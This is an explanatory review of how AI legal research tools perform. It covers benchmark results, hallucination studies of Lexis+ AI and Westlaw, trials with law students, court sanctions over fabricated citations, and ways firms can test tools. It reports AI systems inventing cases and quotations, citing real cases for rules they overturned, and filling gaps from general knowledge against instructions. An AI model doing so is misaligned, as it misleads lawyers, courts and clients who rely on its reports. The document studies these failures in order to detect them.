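Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Research Bench*, describe how the test works. Practising attorneys wrote 413 open-ended questions on US law, built around new sets of facts so that models couldn't rely on memorised answers. Each question has a list of items, about nine on average, that a correct answer must contain. An answer passes only if it includes all of them and its citations hold up. The agents can search the web and a database of court opinions, read pages and store what they find, for up to three hours. These are some of the 13 models in the paper, all from the first half of 2026:

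| Model | Passed without tools (%) | Passed with tools (%) | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.7 | 42.9 | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.8 | 40.0 | 66.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.3 | 38.5 | 52.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.9 | 15.5 | 112.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.2 | 12.6 | 94.4 |

Searching improved results greatly. Every model with tools beat every model without them, so search is well worth the noise it brings. The pass rates look low partly because the marking is strict. A model that got each of nine items right 91% of the time, independently, would pass only 43% of the questions. But many failures were serious, and about 41% of failures missed an item worth the most marks, such as the central legal conclusion. In 4.3% of all runs, the answer met every requirement but failed because a citation was invalid or pointed to the wrong source.

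Models that searched more did not do better. Kimi K2.6 made almost four times as many tool calls as Claude Opus 4.8 and passed about a third as often. On a sample question about leased trailers, Kimi made 174 calls, 117 of them web searches, and met every requirement but cited no authority. A weaker model may search more because it is struggling, so this doesn't prove that extra searching does harm.

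Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tests models on 208 questions that the company keeps private. In the latest results, from 5 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 116 correct (55.77%), and three models tied on 115. Claude Opus 4.8 had passed 91 a few months earlier. This fast progress supports the view that stronger models will solve the problem, although the best of them still failed 92 questions. Among the leaders, Muse Spark 1.3 Max took about five minutes and 59 cents per question, while Claude Fable 5.1 took 57 minutes and $23.06 for the same score. Newer models don't always do better. GPT-6 Astra passed 82 questions, fewer than GPT-5.5 (84) or GPT-5.6 Sol (100).

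Drozdov and colleagues found that questions that turn on whether a rule is still good law were no harder than average, with a pass rate of 28.7% against 27.2% overall. Agents may therefore cope with outdated law better than the single-search systems did, but such questions probably prompt the model to check dates, whereas an old passage in an ordinary search doesn't. Questions that require reconciling several authorities were harder, with a pass rate of 20.4% against 29.9% for the rest, and the gap remained after allowing for the number of required items and sources. Vals AI's own breakdown of these question types covers 14 models, the best of which is Claude Opus 4.8, so it doesn't show whether the November leaders still have this weakness.

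Neither finding isolates the effect of noise, because the authorities that an agent has to reconcile are all relevant, and each agent chooses what to read, so no two models had the same documents. When an answer omits a controlling case, the agent may never have found it, or may have found it and relied on a distractor instead.

Vals AI's *CaseLaw* (2026) comes closer to a reading test because it supplies the documents, recent Canadian judgments. Grok 4.3 came first with 79.31% but passed only 15.38% of the research questions, which suggests that reading supplied cases and finding them are separate skills. The much newer GPT-5.5 scored 66.24%, below GPT-4.1's 69.88%. Vals AI stopped running the test in May, calling it saturated, although the best model still got about a fifth of it wrong. In an earlier version, the company noticed that models often found only part of the relevant text and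 filled in the rest from general knowledge, against instructions. Some questions ask which of several cases is the best precedent, so the test contains distractors, but it has no version without them.

Other legal tests have similar gaps. Vals AI also compared three legal research tools and ChatGPT with human lawyers, and the AI systems did better, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). However, LegalTech Monitor (2025) notes that the three biggest research platforms did not take part. Harvey, a legal AI company, built a benchmark in which agents search a client's files. Clawdbytes (2026), an unofficial summary, describes one task with eight important contracts alongside annual reports and pay plans that may be irrelevant. For its case-law benchmark, Snorkel AI's *BigLaw Bench*, Harvey picked problems that leading models were failing even with web search, so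 its scores will exaggerate how often those models fail in general.

*OpenExempt* (2026) isolates the effect of noise by testing models on which assets a debtor can keep, with and without irrelevant facts or unfounded opinions. But the noise is in the user's account of the facts, not in retrieved documents. The same is true of *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, where models from a single company, OpenAI, sometimes reacted in opposite directions to the same change. A law firm therefore can't assume that the next version of its model will handle noise as the current one does.

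The best evidence on whether capable models resist distractors still comes from outside law. In *Lost in the Noise*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model on clean prompts, but adding a misleading passage cut its score on one document test from 84.0% to 33.0%. DeepSeek-R1 fell only from 70.0% to 63.3%. Giving the models tools and a multi-step plan raised their scores on clean prompts but lowered them on noisy ones, because early mistakes carried into later steps. The models date from 2025 and the passages were written to deceive, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to legal search in December 2026.

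Vals AI has most of what it needs to find out whether current models still have this problem. Its agents already store the documents they fetch. Lawyers could mark which of those documents are needed for a correct answer, and each model could then write its final answer twice, once from everything it collected and once from only the marked documents.

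## What this means for lawyers, courts and the public

Lawyers usually buy a finished research tool rather than choosing the retriever or splitting the documents themselves, and then decide how far to trust its answers. Magesh and colleagues tested how reliable such tools are, using products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate legal research in the United States.

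### Three commercial tools and GPT-4

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly in March 2024, when they had run only one of them, so they could not later keep only the questions that the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from practice papers for the bar exam. Seventy depended on the court or the date, such as whether employers in one federal appeals region must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Another 30 asked for simple facts like the author of an opinion, and 22 rested on a false premise. One of these 22 asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for a solar panel.

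The researchers entered the questions into Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. GPT-4 answered the same questions without retrieving documents. The researchers marked every answer by hand. Another marker independently labelled 48 of the answers and agreed with the original label 85.4% of the time. The last column leaves out incomplete answers, meaning refusals and answers without citations.

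| Tool | Accurate (%) | Incomplete (%) | Hallucinated (%) | Hallucinated, among complete answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 | 46 |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But when the two Thomson Reuters products gave a direct answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the products add other steps and the prompt for GPT-4 told it not to hedge, which probably raised its error rate. Practical Law left many questions unanswered because it searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, not cases and statutes.

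The researchers chose hard questions on purpose, so 17% to 33% is not the error rate of everyday legal research. Nobody outside the companies knows what lawyers typically ask.

Magesh and colleagues also compared each hallucinated answer with the documents the tool had retrieved and judged what had contributed to the error. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI and 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61%. Multiplying these shares by each tool's hallucination rate shows that poor retrieval contributed to hallucinations in about 8% of all Lexis+ AI answers and 7% of Westlaw's, and reasoning errors in about 5% and 20%. Most of the gap between the two hallucination rates therefore came from how Westlaw's generator handled the documents it received. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+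 AI, which gave them more chances to be wrong. These are estimates, since the causes overlap and the researchers couldn't see which parts of each document had reached the generator.

### Real cases cited for the wrong rule

In one answer, Lexis+ AI described when police may search a car for a driver's identity papers. It relied on a California decision known as *Arturo D.* and cited *People v. Lopez* in support. *Lopez* is still good law, but it overturned *Arturo D.* The stated rule is therefore wrong and the citation does not support it, yet a lawyer who clicked the link would find a real judgment about car searches.

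Westlaw's tool made a different kind of mistake with a dispute over the online game *Second Life*. It reported that the court had recognised players' intellectual property in what they created, when the court had only been describing an announcement by the company that ran the game. The tool also stated rules from overruled cases without citing any case for them. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software drops citations that carry a warning flag but leaves the sentence in place, which removes the one clue that would have warned the reader.

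The companies had promised more than this. LexisNexis had claimed "hallucination-free" citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and granted access only after the first results came out. LexisNexis released a second generation of its product after the testing and said it had promised linked citations free of hallucination, "not perfection".

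The published rates describe products from spring 2024, and Lexis+ AI's answers were changing during the study. Vals AI's 2025 comparison of legal research tools didn't update those rates, because the three biggest platforms didn't take part.

### Lawyers with AI and lawyers without it

Unaided lawyers make mistakes too, so a tool's error rate alone isn't enough to decide whether to use it. *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, an Insurance Thought Leadership article by a researcher who ran one of the main trials, argues that lawyers who use AI should be compared with similar lawyers who don't. It also concedes that reviewing and correcting AI-assisted work has often been slower than doing the work directly, especially for highly skilled lawyers.

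The trials so far have used law students. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) randomly assigned students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4 and graded their work blind. Students worked much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and unevenly.

Schwarcz and other colleagues then compared two newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025): Vincent AI, a RAG tool from the company vLex, and o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering but had no legal database. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), a law school magazine, 127 students each completed six tasks, such as drafting a contract or writing to a client, with two done using Vincent, two using o1-preview and two without AI. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. Productivity, roughly the quality produced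 per minute, rose in five of the six tasks, with significant gains of 38% to 115% for Vincent and 34% to 140% for o1-preview. At those rates, a student using Vincent would need 47% to 72% of the usual time to produce work of the same standard.

vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) reports that students using Vincent had far fewer hallucinations in their work than students using o1-preview, and fewer than students working without AI. vLex sells Vincent, so the safer reading is that the tool didn't add errors to students' work. That would still be a strong result for retrieval, because o1-preview improved productivity by a similar amount but produced more hallucinations.

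The trial timed the students but not the senior lawyer who would have to review their work, and students may gain more from help than an experienced specialist would. It also measured students working with the tool, who could correct its errors before handing in their work, while Magesh and colleagues measured the tool's raw answers. The two results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that a tool with a substantial error rate can still be useful to someone who checks its answers.

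Another worry is that lawyers who rely on AI will lose the skill to check it. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an interview with Schwarcz, describes a later randomised trial in which students used AI to synthesise legal materials, apply rules and revise their analysis. Students who used it early did better afterwards, even without it, which surprised the researchers. The interview also covers the risks of using AI for revision, so when a lawyer uses AI may matter as much as which tool they use.

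### Invented cases in the court record

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported that it held about 712 decisions, some 90% of them from 2025. By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to the legal technology company Vaquill. Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) reports that most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. In the United States, about 60% involved self-represented people and 40% lawyers as of early June, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). In the United Kingdom, the barrister Matthew Lee's tracker, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached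 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

These numbers can't be turned into error rates, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI. They also include only errors that judges noticed and wrote about. An invented case is easy to expose because looking up the citation takes seconds and shows whether the case exists. To expose a misread case, someone has to read it and disagree with the filing about its meaning, and a judge may treat the mistake as ordinary bad argument. Errors in research that never reaches a court aren't counted. Misread sources are therefore probably undercounted, although nobody has measured by how much.

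Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records misrepresented cases separately from fabricated ones, and the two often appear together. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023, lists ten fabricated cases and seven misrepresented ones. A November 2025 entry from the UK's Upper Tribunal lists one fabricated case and four misrepresented ones. Perhaps the fabricated case prompted the tribunal to read the others closely. If so, the tribunal could easily have missed four misrepresented cases in a filing with no fabricated one.

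A recent case shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether retrieval was involved. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026) reports that lawyers for the insurer State Farm apologised to a Los Angeles court in August 2026 for fake cases in their filings in a dispute over rebuilding a house after a fire. According to Brinsa's commentary *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, the law firm's own review found seven nonexistent cases across eight filings, along with invented quotations from real cases. One of the lawyers had used Irys, a platform built for legal work, and wrongly believed that it was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations automatically.

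Irys now advertises a case-law search and a separate citation check, but Brinsa points out that this doesn't establish which features the lawyer had or used. A search of real judgments returns real judgments, so the seven invented cases suggest that the model wrote those citations itself instead of retrieving them. A judge later ordered a State Farm attorney to pay $999.99, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. That is one cent below the level at which California requires a notice to the State Bar.

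In the other example, AI may not have been involved. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, cited a nonexistent 2024 case, *R v J*, three times in its written reasons for continuing to prosecute a child. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that the prosecutor said the citation was an error for *R v JTB*, a real 2009 House of Lords decision. The judges called the episode "unsatisfactory" but decided that it did not affect the outcome. They did not say how the citation got into the record.

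The family's lawyers also argued that the principles attributed to *R v J* were not in *R v JTB* either. Looking up *R v J* immediately shows that the name is invented, but assessing the lawyers' argument requires reading the 2009 decision in *R v JTB*. Three months earlier, the CPS had admitted putting AI-generated cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal. LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) counts two such cases.

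### The work of checking ten answers

A lawyer may ask a research tool ten questions while preparing one piece of advice. If each answer has a probability *p* of containing an unsupported claim, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* answers contains one is

$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

Das and colleagues found that GPT-5 with BM25 retrieval made an unsupported claim in 8.3% of answers on Luxembourg's civil code and 20.1% of answers on the GDPR. The table also uses hallucination rates for Lexis+ AI and Westlaw that are based on a different definition.

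| Share of answers affected | Five questions (%) | Ten questions (%) | Twenty questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% (civil code) | 35 | 58 | 82 |
| 17% (Lexis+ AI) | 61 | 84 | 98 |
| 20.1% (GDPR) | 67 | 89 | 99 |
| 33% (Westlaw) | 86 | 98 | over 99 |

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Ten questions on one client's problem often concern the same area of law, and a tool that is weak in that area may fail on several of them. The chance of at least one bad answer would then be lower than the table shows, but a lawyer who got one bad answer would be more likely to have others. The expected number of bad answers in ten would still be 0.8 for the lowest rate and 3.3 for the highest.

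A claim that Das and colleagues count as unsupported may still be true. Their figures also leave out false claims that a retrieved passage supports, such as a deadline copied from a proposal that is not yet law.

Answers with more claims take longer to check. The GPT-5 answers on the GDPR averaged 17.9 claims, and the civil code answers averaged 7.5. If a lawyer needs two minutes per claim, a GDPR answer takes about 36 minutes to check and a civil code answer takes 15. Ten GDPR answers would take about six hours and contain about 179 claims, of which about three are unsupported. A tool that saves 25 minutes of research per question would therefore save time on the civil code answers but lose time on the GDPR answers. The two minutes and the 25 minutes are assumptions, which a firm can replace with its own measurements.

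Few lawyers will check 179 claims with equal care, and they don't need to. In the breach example, the advice depends on the deadline, who must receive the notice and the exception for low-risk breaches. Checking those points against Articles 33 and 34 takes a few minutes and covers the errors that would harm the client. A shorter answer with exact citations is therefore more useful to a careful user than a fuller one, even if the fuller one scores higher on a benchmark.

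### What citation checkers can't find

Software can do some of this work. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers a free Citation Lookup that shows whether a case exists. Its version for developers compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its collection. Commercial citators, which track whether later courts have overruled or weakened a case, come with paid research subscriptions, but the project is building a free one. Hicks matches kinds of mistake to the checks that catch them, and the table does the same for the errors described above.

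| Error | Example | Quickest check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | *R v J* | Looking up the citation |
| The case exists but the quotation doesn't | State Farm's filings | Searching the judgment for the words |
| The cited case has been overruled | *Arturo D.* cited on its own | A citator |
| A valid case is cited for a rule it overturned | *Arturo D.* cited through *Lopez* | Reading the cited case |
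| A party's statement appears as the court's ruling | The *Second Life* dispute | Reading the passage in context |
| A controlling case or exception is missing | An answer that gives a rule without its exception | A separate search |

A citator would show *Lopez* as good law, because it is. A citation checker also can't help when a tool has dropped the citation to an overruled case, as Magesh and colleagues suspect Westlaw's has. Hicks also cites recent tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, an error that no database lookup can detect.

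Some products use a language model to judge whether a source supports a claim. These judgments can help a lawyer decide what to read first, but the evidence for them is too weak for them to replace reading. In Das and colleagues' legal tests, most of the contradictions that RefChecker reported were false alarms.

Asking the model that wrote the text to correct it is even riskier. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to fix the errors and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented and fined the lawyer $1,000.

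### Duties of lawyers and judges

Most American states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's model rules. Rule 1.1 requires competence, and Rule 5.3 requires reasonable efforts to ensure that non-lawyers' work meets the lawyer's own obligations. Magesh and colleagues think both rules are relevant to AI tools. They also point out that lawyers can't weigh the risks of a product if its maker publishes no error rates. A lawyer then has to either check every proposition, which uses up much of the time saved, or rely on a tool of unknown quality.

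The State Farm filings suggest that, regardless of published error rates, a lawyer should at least know whether a tool searched a database for the question, which database and how recent it is, and what the tool's citation check covers before relying on it. The judge in the Claude case wrote that "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse".

Responsibility also extends to lawyers who didn't write the text. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers broke conduct rules over AI-generated authorities in a brief. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for it. In Massachusetts, a judge removed a lawyer from a case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI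 Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Several of these penalties are small compared with the cost of a lawsuit, and courts impose them for the errors that are easiest to find. A lawyer who cites a real case for a rule the court rejected is more likely to lose the point than to be sanctioned, and the client may never find out why.

By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had issued orders requiring lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI. A judge learns from a disclosure that a brief may contain errors, but not where they are. Requiring each party to attach the passage it relies on, with the page number, would help more. An invented case would have no passage to attach, and a judge could compare a real passage with the claim in a minute or two. The rule would add work for honest filers. People without lawyers would need clear instructions, but most of them can copy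 a paragraph from a free database.

### People without a lawyer

People who can't afford a lawyer often have to choose between an AI answer and no advice. An imperfect tool is therefore more valuable to them than to a law firm, but also more dangerous, because they are less able to spot a wrong rule. The trials described here all recruited law students, so they don't show whether AI improves the decisions of people with no legal training. A trial with tenants or benefits claimants would be more useful for public policy than another with students.

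Lay users are also likely to ask questions based on a mistaken idea of the law. Magesh and colleagues found the highest accuracy on false-premise questions, but they tested only 22 of them and, for these questions alone, counted a refusal as correct if it mentioned finding no pertinent sources. Das and colleagues found higher error rates on false-premise questions than on ordinary ones in most of their comparisons. It therefore seems safer for users to ask an open question, such as "Do I have to register this?", than to ask "How do I register this?"

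Lay users can do some checks themselves, since Citation Lookup is free and official websites publish most statutes. Anyone using a chatbot to work out a deadline should ask for the exact provision, read it on the official site and confirm the deadline with the court or agency. If the chatbot gives an answer without a source, it is better to look elsewhere than to ask it whether it is sure.

Organisations that offer chatbots to the public can't pass all of this responsibility on to users. Magesh and colleagues mention a Canadian airline that was held liable for negligent misrepresentation because of what its chatbot told a customer. A public agency that gives claimants an AI assistant should therefore set it to decline to answer more often than a law firm would, and let people contact a member of staff when it does.

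### Tests to run before buying

Benchmark rankings change with the collection, as Kanon 2's did between the Victorian manual and the Canadian judgments. A firm needs to test candidate tools on its own documents, with questions from past matters whose answers its lawyers already know. The questions should use clients' wording, not the wording of the documents. Several variations would separate the causes of failure:

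- Ask each question against the whole collection, then again with the search restricted to the right document. If the answer improves, the search or the surrounding noise is at fault.
- If the answer is still wrong, open the text that the software extracted from the document. A missing strikethrough or a fused footnote marker points to preparation, and clean text points to the generator.
- Add a near-identical contract from another client, or a repealed version of the statute, and see whether the answer changes.
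- Remove the governing clause and see whether the tool says that it can't find one.

A flawless sales demonstration is weak evidence that a tool is accurate, because a tool that is wrong 14% of the time will still answer 20 questions without an error about once in 20 attempts. If a tool gets 17 out of 100 questions wrong, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 26%. A test of that size is enough to reject a bad product, but choosing between two similar ones would take several hundred questions.

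Someone may also have to type in the questions by hand, because a tool's terms of service may forbid automated access, as LexisNexis's did when Magesh and colleagues ran their study. Two lawyers should grade the answers against the sources without knowing which tool produced them, and record how long this takes, since vendors' figures leave out checking time. The same lawyers should research some of the questions without any tool, to measure the firm's own error rate.

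The firm should withhold half of the questions from the vendor and rerun that half after each major update. A vendor that has seen the questions can fix those particular answers without improving the tool. Magesh and colleagues held back a random half of their dataset for a similar reason.
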